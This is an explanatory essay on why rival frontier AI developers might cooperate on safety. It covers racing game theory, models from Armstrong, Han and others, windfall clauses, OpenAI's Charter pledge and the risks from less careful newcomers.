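# Cooperation among leading AI developers and limits on unsafe newcomers

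## Why rival AI developers might cooperate, and why newcomers matter

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines cooperation among AI developers as rival companies each taking an acceptable level of care in building their systems, on the understanding that the others will do the same. The companies remain free to compete on everything else. But care takes time, and a company that spends months testing a model may fall behind one that does not.

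The rivals are frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Several of their chief executives have said they expect systems as able as human experts within a few years. Such systems could be transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think the same technology poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Entrants are developers outside the leading group that reach, or try to reach, dangerous capability.

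### Leaders and followers in late 2026

The leading AI developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are all American. Each released a new flagship model within ten days in November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic both score about 174 on the research institute Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark results, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post of 26 November. The previous generation was nearly as close, at 166 for OpenAI and 164 for Anthropic, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Google led a different index until Fable 5.2 passed it, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.

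Meta, also American, is close to these three. Its Muse Wonder came fourth in a November ranking based on users' votes, in which the best Chinese model came 22nd, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba follow the American ones. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. The gap is usually expressed as lead time, the time a follower needs to match a capability the leader already has. Epoch put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models,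 estimated a gap of about 4.4 months for open-weight models as a class, based on data up to 1 September.

The gap looks smaller on other measures. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the top Chinese model trailed by only 3 per cent on LiveBench, a test of questions and puzzles. A percentage gap on a test can't be converted into months, but none of these figures suggests that the leaders are years ahead.

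### The race to the bottom

Most companies have reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are all weaker for AI. Customers cannot inspect a neural network for hidden faults, and even its developer cannot measure the risks with much confidence. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it has, so it has too little incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

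Competition weakens these incentives further. Suppose finishing first is worth more than finishing second, and one company shortens its testing to move faster. Its chance of finishing first rises and everyone else's falls, so the others shorten their testing too. Their chances end up roughly where they started, but their systems are riskier. In this race to the bottom, each rival cuts safety because it expects the others to, though all would prefer that nobody did. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they avoid such a race is that regulation, liability and market pressure have set a minimum level of safety in established industries.

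The argument depends on coming first being very valuable, which it may not be. Later entrants can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they do better. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and present their analysis as a study of the pessimistic case. However, their analysis does not assume a finish line, since companies that only want to stay ahead of each other feel the same pressure, especially when the gap is small.

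A table with two firms shows the trap. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which focuses mainly on rival states, but the structure is the same for companies. Higher numbers are better for the firm named.

| | Firm B takes care | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

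If B takes care, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by taking care. Racing gives A more in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Solving it requires changing the payoffs. Trust alone is not enough, because a firm certain that its rival would take care would still do better by racing.

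Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race makes loss of control, misuse and preventive war more likely, and these would harm the winner too. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, who might steal or copy the winning model or sabotage the project. With these values, a firm with a careful rival neither gains nor loses by racing, so it should still race if it has the slightest doubt that its rival will be careful.

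If the prize for racing alone falls again, to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare each if they hunt alone.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Revised payoffs | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Racing alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Taking care alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reply to a careful rival | Race | Either | Take care |
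| Best reply to a racing rival | Race | Race | Race |
| Confidence in the rival that justifies care | None is enough | Certainty, and then only a tie | More than one half |

The last row follows from a rule that Askell and colleagues state in general form. Let *p* be the probability that the rival takes care. Let *a* be the payoff when both take care, *b* the payoff for taking care alone, *c* the payoff for racing alone and *d* the payoff when both race. Taking care is the better choice when

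*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the stag-hunt numbers this becomes 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > ½. The threshold of one half is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes. The advice still differs between the two games. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma should race until someone alters the payoffs, whereas a firm in a stag hunt should do whatever it expects its rival to do, and so has a strong reason to show the rival that it will take care.

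Askell and colleagues point out that trusting a rival more can give a firm less reason to cooperate. Suppose a mutual race is so dangerous that each firm scores −1, while a firm that races alone still scores 4. Each firm then does best by holding back if it expects the other to race, and by racing if it trusts the other to hold back.

The game the companies are in depends partly on what they believe. An executive who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma where a more worried colleague sees a stag hunt. Each company may also think it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going, as Felstead (2026) describes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. He cites the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, calling for a six-month halt to training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company stopped because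 none could be confident that the others would.

Repeated interaction helps companies cooperate. A firm that cuts corners this year can expect retaliation next year, and repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt. Very rapid progress would reduce that benefit by leaving fewer chances to retaliate. Rivals must also notice the offence to retaliate, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has quietly reduced its testing.

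### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions from the same rule. The examples below come from a companion article, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the others to take care (*p* is high) | A developer discloses how much it spends on safety |
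| Shared upside | Joint care pays well (*a* is high) | Fraud and compliance staff from different companies meet to swap methods, and all of them manage risk better |
| Low exposure | A careful firm loses little if another cheats (*b* is high) | The EU bars electronics with lead solder, so a maker that keeps using lead takes no EU sales from one that switched |
| Low advantage | Cheating gains little (*c* is low) | A non-standard USB connector fits almost no devices |
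| Shared downside | Everyone suffers if nobody takes care (*d* is low) | After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, US operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants |

In the stag-hunt example, raising the reward for joint care from 3 to 4 lowers the confidence a firm needs in its rival from one half to one third. Cutting the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 1 has the same effect. When the rival races, a change half as large is enough, either raising the payoff for taking care alone from 0 to one half or lowering the payoff when both race from 1 to one half. Protecting the careful firm against a rival that cheats can therefore do as much as increasing the reward for joint care.

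The solder and USB examples make cooperation on AI look easier than it is. Customs officers can test solder, and a wrong plug fails at once, but nobody has an equally quick test for whether a frontier model is safe. Askell and colleagues also argue that cooperation is harder when the front-runners are close, because a small saving of time can then decide who leads. The November scores show such a close race.

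### Forms of cooperation

The loosest form of cooperation is exchanging information. Developers can tell one another about hazards, failures and test methods while each keeps full control of its own plans. This changes what firms know and expect but leaves their payoffs mostly unchanged, so it can be enough in a stag hunt but rarely is in a prisoner's dilemma.

Common standards go further by defining what counts as taking care, which makes a breach easier to recognise, but someone still has to enforce them. The US chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, has a weaker reputation than the nuclear operators' body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

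With a verified promise, a company commits to some conduct and an outsider checks that it complies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which supplies information, from enforcement, which penalizes breaches. Binding agreements add enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 1 for racing removes the gain from cheating on a careful rival, and a penalty of more than 2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for imposing such penalties on major powers.

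Rival developers can end their contest by merging or by one assisting the other. In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI is AI at least as able as the best humans across cognitive work.

Stronger commitments bring more legal risk. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and Felstead observes that the features most likely to make a joint pause hold, such as notification, checks and consequences for defectors, would also prove an agreement among competitors.

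### Newcomers

So far we have considered two firms that can observe and respond to each other, but a third developer outside their arrangement changes their incentives. Suppose an entrant might overtake both firms while they take care, which lowers the value of joint care from 3 to 2. A firm that races stays ahead of the entrant, so the other payoffs stay the same. In the stag hunt, a firm now gains no more from joint care than from racing alone, so care is not the better choice even if the two leaders trust each other completely.

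Anthropic has made the same point about real slowdowns, warning in an essay Felstead quotes that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work keeps up, without stopping development. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Epoch's estimate of that lead would allow a delay of six or seven months.

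The warning assumes that the followers are less careful, and the evidence for that is thin. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades from the Future of Life Institute's mid-2025 index of companies' readiness to manage extreme risks. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek scored zero, while Anthropic came first with a D. The order fits the usual picture of careful leaders and careless followers, but the leaders' low grades give little reason to think that keeping them ahead is enough to keep anyone safe. The grades are also more than a year old and cover stated plans and research more than day-to-day practice.

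There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted tighter controls on China so that the United States would have room to slow down, and none had a clear figure. They implied that a larger lead is always better. One way to enlarge the lead is to speed up American AI development, which pacing is supposed to prevent.

Holding back the followers avoids that contradiction but raises another problem, because measures that keep out careless developers can also keep out competitors. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and says OpenAI is on course for about $70 billion a year. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's data showed that the best open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on one index, at 30 per cent of the price. A ban on such models would protect the leaders from some of their cheapest competition,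 whether or not it improved safety, and leaders who helped to write the ban could shape it to suit themselves.

The safety benefit and the commercial benefit are hard to separate because both come from a wider gap between the leaders and their rivals. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. It also has fewer rivals to hold down its prices. Felstead accepts a narrow legal route for safety agreements but wants conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Barriers against newcomers call for the same caution, because they give the leaders time that they can use to build more capable models unless a rule or an agreement governs how they use it.

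## What models of an AI race predict about safety, rivals and information

The payoff table in the previous section gave each firm two choices, to take care or to race. Real developers choose how much care to take, and how much they can take without falling behind depends on how close their rivals are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model that includes both the level of care and the gap between rivals. They assume that the first team to finish will have an extremely powerful AI, and they ask how safe that team will have made it.

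### A race in which caution costs speed

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a careful team can lose to a less capable one that takes fewer precautions.

The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the safety level the winner chose, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race ends with the first AI.

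A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins safely, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The outcome then depends on the two strongest teams and on Δ, the gap in capability between them. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Overtaking gives the second team a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

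(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. The following results are for a gap of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's payoff if it stays behind | Second team's payoff if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
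| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader goes right up to the point where its rival would start to compete. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 eliminates the danger, although neither team becomes more capable or learns anything new about safety.

The formula does not include the leader's own capability. Two equally matched teams take no precautions, however skilled they are, unless their enmity is zero. The near-tie in November's benchmark scores resembles this case, though benchmark points do not convert into the model's units of capability.

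Enmity may be high between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind an adversary. Armstrong and colleagues allow that enmity could exceed 1, meaning a team would prefer a disaster to its rival winning, but they do not analyze that case.

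### What changes when teams know more

To compare different states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. When μ is large, teams usually differ a lot in capability, so skimping on safety gains them little, but a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one when μ is small.

Teams that know nothing, not even their own capability, all choose the same safety level, so each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

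A team that knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others' chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the same maximum. A strong team can be careful because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk to try to win. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
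|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, disaster is never more likely when teams know no one's capability than when they know their own or everyone's. When capability counts for little and enmity is moderate or low, teams that know only their own capability are in more danger than teams that know everyone's, as in the first column. Full knowledge is more dangerous when capability counts for more or enmity is at its maximum. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent with full knowledge and 33 per cent when teams know only their own capability.

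This is because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks with safety if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even a very strong leader takes such risks if another strong team is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that total ignorance described AI research fairly well, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Public rankings of models have since brought frontier developers closer to full knowledge, at least about the systems they have released.

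This finding concerns knowledge of who is ahead, so it is not an argument against sharing safety information. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous behaviour, or explains how it tests for one, reveals little about its position in the race. It does reveal its position if it publishes capability results before a release or discloses how far along an unreleased system is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more when capability and enmity are both low and keep their knowledge private otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

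Sharing technology can reduce both enmity and the leader's advantage. If it cuts that advantage from 0.2 to 0.1, enmity must also fall by half to keep the leader as careful as before. Restricting a rival's access to technology can increase both enmity and the advantage, and if they rise in the same proportion, the leader is no safer.

### When extra teams raise the danger

If capabilities are public, every extra team increases the danger, because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is μ/(*n* + 1), a third of the whole range of capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five. Extra teams also increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so bears less of the risk that its own recklessness creates.

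When teams know only their own capability, the effect of extra teams depends on how much capability matters (μ). With μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent. With μ = 5, the same increase lowers the chance from 3 to 1 per cent, because all five teams are much less likely to be weak enough to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. Splitting teams would help only in rare cases, and the separated teams would have to forget how capable the others were.

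In the model, when teams have full knowledge, a newcomer changes the leader's behaviour only if it ranks first or second. Restrictions would therefore do most good by limiting strong challengers rather than simply reducing the number of developers. Strong challengers are also the competitors that established companies would most like to exclude.

The model does not include careless developers who trail the leaders, though they are the usual worry about newcomers. All its teams share the same enmity and aims, so they differ in caution only because they differ in capability or in what they know. In the model, a team that builds the same AI a year after the winner can do no harm. Yet some real developers seem to care less about safety than others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed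 safety concerns.

### Short races, long races and the case for enforcement

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a firm either takes costly safety precautions or skips them and works faster. Firms earn some money every round from intermediate products. The first to complete all the rounds wins a large final prize, which firms split if they finish together. A firm that skips precautions may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Firms tend to copy whichever firms are doing well instead of calculating the best strategy.

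In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the earnings along the way. An unsafe firm moves *v* times as fast as a safe one, and a firm that always skips precautions has a risk *r* of a setback. Two unsafe firms therefore reach the prize *v* times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *r*. They do better per round than two safe firms if (1 − *r*)*v* > 1, or equivalently if *r* < 1 − 1/*v*.

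Imitation can still spread unsafe behaviour when the risk is higher than that, because an unsafe firm that races a safe one takes the whole prize. In one race against a safe rival and another against an unsafe one, a safe firm wins half a prize in total, all from the first race. An unsafe firm wins one and a half prizes, and wins them *v* times as fast. Skipping precautions therefore spreads until *r* reaches 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe firms are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the risk falls into three zones.

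| Risk of a setback with two teams | With five teams | What firms end up doing | What is best for the firms as a group | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Below 0.33 | Skip precautions | Skipping them | Harmful |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.94 | Skip precautions | Following them | Helpful |
| Above 0.78 | Above 0.94 | Follow precautions | Following them | None |

Han and colleagues call these the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. The dilemma zone grows with the number of teams, because a single reckless firm can take the prize from all the careful ones. This supports the idea that newcomers increase the need for enforcement, even if they are no less responsible than the leaders.

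In a long race, firms care more about what they earn in each round than about the distant final prize, and retaliation becomes effective. Han and colleagues include firms that start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. In one of their examples, firms share earnings of 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and nobody detects unsafe work. These reciprocating firms prevail over unsafe ones once the risk of a setback exceeds 25 per cent, but firms' joint earnings are higher without precautions until the risk reaches 50 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, precautions therefore reduce joint earnings, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

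The length of the race also affects which penalties work. In the model, a firm caught skipping precautions loses its earnings for that round, which is a serious loss in a long race but trivial when a huge prize is close. Fines on current products might therefore do little to restrain a developer that expects transformative AI within a few years.

The claim that enforcement can do harm rests on a narrow measure of welfare, the average payoff of the firms in the race. In the main version, only the firm that took the risk suffers from a setback. Han and colleagues also test a version in which its rivals suffer too, but neither version counts people outside the race. If each disaster in a short race also caused outsiders losses worth nine times the prize, the risk at which precautions become worthwhile would fall from 33 per cent to about 3 per cent. Mass death would harm outsiders far more than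 that, so the innovation zone is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. It makes more sense for ordinary product failures, where the firm that skipped precautions bears much of the loss.

### Voluntary pledges and uneven networks

To punish unsafe work only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, think this is rarely possible, because the effects of a new technology are hard to predict before people use it widely and hard to control afterwards. They propose instead to punish only firms that promised to be safe and broke the promise.

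Before each race, two firms can agree to follow precautions throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. A firm that refuses may skip precautions without penalty, but its rival is then free to skip them too. If a firm accepts and then cheats, either the other firm or an outside institution slows it down. Punishing a rival also slows down the firm that does it, so some firms leave the punishing to others.

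This arrangement stops a firm from openly racing while its rival takes care, which was the firm's best option in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If a firm refuses to pledge, its rival races too, so an honest firm chooses between joint care, worth 3, and a mutual race, worth 2. A firm can try for the payoff of 4 only by breaking its pledge, which the penalty is meant to deter. In the innovation zone, where a mutual race has a higher payoff than joint care, both firms decline to pledge and lose nothing.

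In simulations, Han and colleagues found that these pledges produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, without suppressing risk-taking in the innovation zone. But the result depends on firms noticing when a rival cheats, and the model assumes they always do. The races also involve only two firms. With more firms, one newcomer's refusal to join could release everyone else from the agreement, or leave them bound while the newcomer raced ahead.

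In the models so far, every firm is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed up to about a thousand simulated firms on networks in which each competes only with its neighbours. When all the firms had the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. When a few firms had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much less common in both short and long races. It fell further when a firm's neighbours also tended to compete with one another.

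Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could therefore concentrate on a few influential firms and let their behaviour spread. That may suit the wider AI industry, where thousands of companies watch a handful of leaders. It is less reassuring about the leaders themselves, because three or four companies that all compete directly with one another look more like the fully connected groups, in which the dilemma was worst.

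### Sharing the prize

Besides penalties, another way to discourage racing is to make losing less painful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, mainly out of concern for fairness. Under the clause, AI developers would promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice* and found that it could also make the race safer.

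Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner must donate. Let *d* be how much worse a firm rates those donations than winning and keeping the money, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

If *d* is below 1, this factor is less than 1 and shrinks as the pledge grows. The winner keeps less, and some of the money goes to causes the loser values. This narrows the difference between winning and losing, so the second team has less reason to gamble and the leader can be more careful. The table applies the formula to a gap of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a *d* of 0.4.

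| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Second team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Both teams gain from the clause, even though the leader gives most of the prize away. Without it, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of ending up with nothing because of a disaster, so it does better with a smaller share of a safe prize.

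The clause is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. If the gap is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 even without the clause. A pledge of 29 per cent then achieves complete safety but raises the leader's payoff only from 0.80 to 0.88. Bova and colleagues also compared firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead with firms that sign afterwards, and found that learning the order rarely gives a firm a strong reason to back out.

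Each firm might prefer that only its rivals sign, so Bova and colleagues make the clause take effect only when every competitor has joined. That works for a fixed group of companies, but a single newcomer that stays out keeps the clause from applying to anyone. The winner might also refuse to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that its enormous profits could make it powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause would then fail in the situation it was meant for, and rivals who foresaw this would have no reason to slow down.

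### One winner, costly safety and known risks

All of these predictions depend on simplifying assumptions. The most important is that there is one winner, or at least one overwhelming prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a winner could dominate the others. They imagine AI progressing through a series of capability levels, and suggest that a developer at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but perhaps not one at level 29.

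Such a large lead may be hard to build because advancing the frontier could become steadily more expensive. It may also be hard to protect from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would stop the best-resourced states.

If second place is still worth a lot, enmity is lower and the leader can be safer. But if several developers finish, each one could cause a disaster. Suppose the leader has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and four followers each have an 80 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid disaster is only 39 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner, which gives 95 per cent. Dropping the single-winner assumption therefore makes the race less intense but makes careless followers a greater concern.

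Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, could still produce a single winner by turning a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but argue that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no developer would have won.

Another assumption is that safety always slows a team down. Some of it probably does not, because an AI system that ignores instructions or breaks its users' files is also a bad product. Suppose teams lose no speed by raising safety from 0 to 0.5. At an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader can then choose a safety level of 0.7, instead of 0.2 in the original model, because a rival that drops below 0.5 gets no faster and so cannot overtake it. Standards or research that reduce the time precautions take could therefore help even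 if the companies trust each other no more than before. The danger remains for precautions that do slow development, such as long tests before release or a decision not to train a system at all.

The models also assume that the risk is known. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their exact chance of disaster, and Han and colleagues' zones depend on a single figure for the risk of a setback. Real developers must estimate these risks, and even responsible ones are likely to disagree. Rendall and colleagues point to the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious member of a group decides the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them goes ahead. This can happen even if none of them is racing or acting in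 bad faith. Sharing evidence about hazards can reduce such errors, a benefit of openness that the models leave out.

### Racing for a lead to spend on safety

The formula Δ/*e* can be read as an argument for racing, since a leader far enough ahead can choose complete safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for the United States in June 2024. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and that the country could "cash in" part of that lead when it needed more time to make AI safe.

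Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down would slow safety research. They say researchers need powerful models to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and they hope AI systems will soon do much of the safety research themselves. On this view, a developer that slows down would reach the dangerous stage later without being better prepared for it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing undermines the safety research it relies on. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe while a developer's most capable system stays below the limit of what the developer can handle safely. Safety research raises that limit, and testing shows how close it is. But the developer must be able to stop when a test shows that the next system would cross the limit.

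Much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop, and a developer in a race has great difficulty stopping. Tests for dangerous abilities, audits for hidden aims and forecasts of progress all produce warnings, and methods for using untrusted AI systems safely work only up to a certain level of capability. A developer that cannot hold back gains little from the warnings or from knowing that it has reached that level.

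Racing also leaves less time at each stage. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it as an assistant, before a stronger one replaces it. Better models do help safety research, as supporters of racing argue, but that does not make up for the lost time, because a slower developer would have the same models for longer. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. Some preparations, such as passing laws or reaching international agreements, do not speed up when AI development does.

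The argument is weaker against a developer that races early and slows down later. Such a developer gives up time with today's fairly harmless models to gain more time with dangerous ones, when safety research may be worth more. Aschenbrenner proposed roughly this strategy. Whether it works depends on how large a lead the developer can build and whether it will then slow down.

Rendall and colleagues question whether China would let the United States reach superintelligence first without attacking, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would make safety a priority once ahead. A company faces a smaller version of the same problem. Its managers would have to give up their lead when it was most valuable, and they would need to be sure that no rival was closer than it seemed.

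*Racing to the Precipice* does not support every way of getting ahead either. The gap in its formula is the difference in capability before anyone cuts corners. A team that pulls ahead by testing less raises its score but not its capability, and it would lose that gain if it restored the tests. A team that leads through better research or more computing power can give up some of its lead to improve safety. But if building that lead alarms the rival, enmity rises and the leader needs a larger gap for the same level of safety.

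Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's central argument is that a rival is less likely to race if it does not see others racing. They also argue that cooperation could raise the value of joint care in their payoff table from 3 to 5. If their other payoffs stayed the same, a one-in-three chance that its rival will take care would be enough to justify a firm taking care too. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they consider that case unrealistic. It is more realistic for newcomers, who may see the leaders' restraint as their best chance of catching up.

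## Promises to stop or slow that depend on competitors

A developer that slows down alone may fall behind, so several companies have made safety promises that depend on what their rivals do. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

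OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for the promise and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a promise like this makes the leader safer by removing its closest rival. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second team and 0.3 ahead of the third, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the second team drops out, the leader is 0.3 ahead of its closest rival, so its safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster halves to 40 per cent. If the second team's help also adds 0.2 to the leader's capability, the leader chooses complete safety. Much of this benefit would be lost if the third team were a strong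 newcomer.

The promise also gives competitors a reason to be careful, because a careless project would not qualify for the help. But the Charter names no judge, so OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a competitor's values and precautions were good enough, and a company that wants to keep going can always find fault with a rival. OpenAI would also have to estimate the rival's chance of success, which depends on unreleased systems it cannot see. The Charter does not define assistance either, which could mean handing over staff and computing power or only sharing safety methods.

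The promise suits a race with an obvious leader, so a close race creates another difficulty. Two companies as evenly matched as OpenAI and Anthropic might both be within two years of AGI, with neither clearly ahead.

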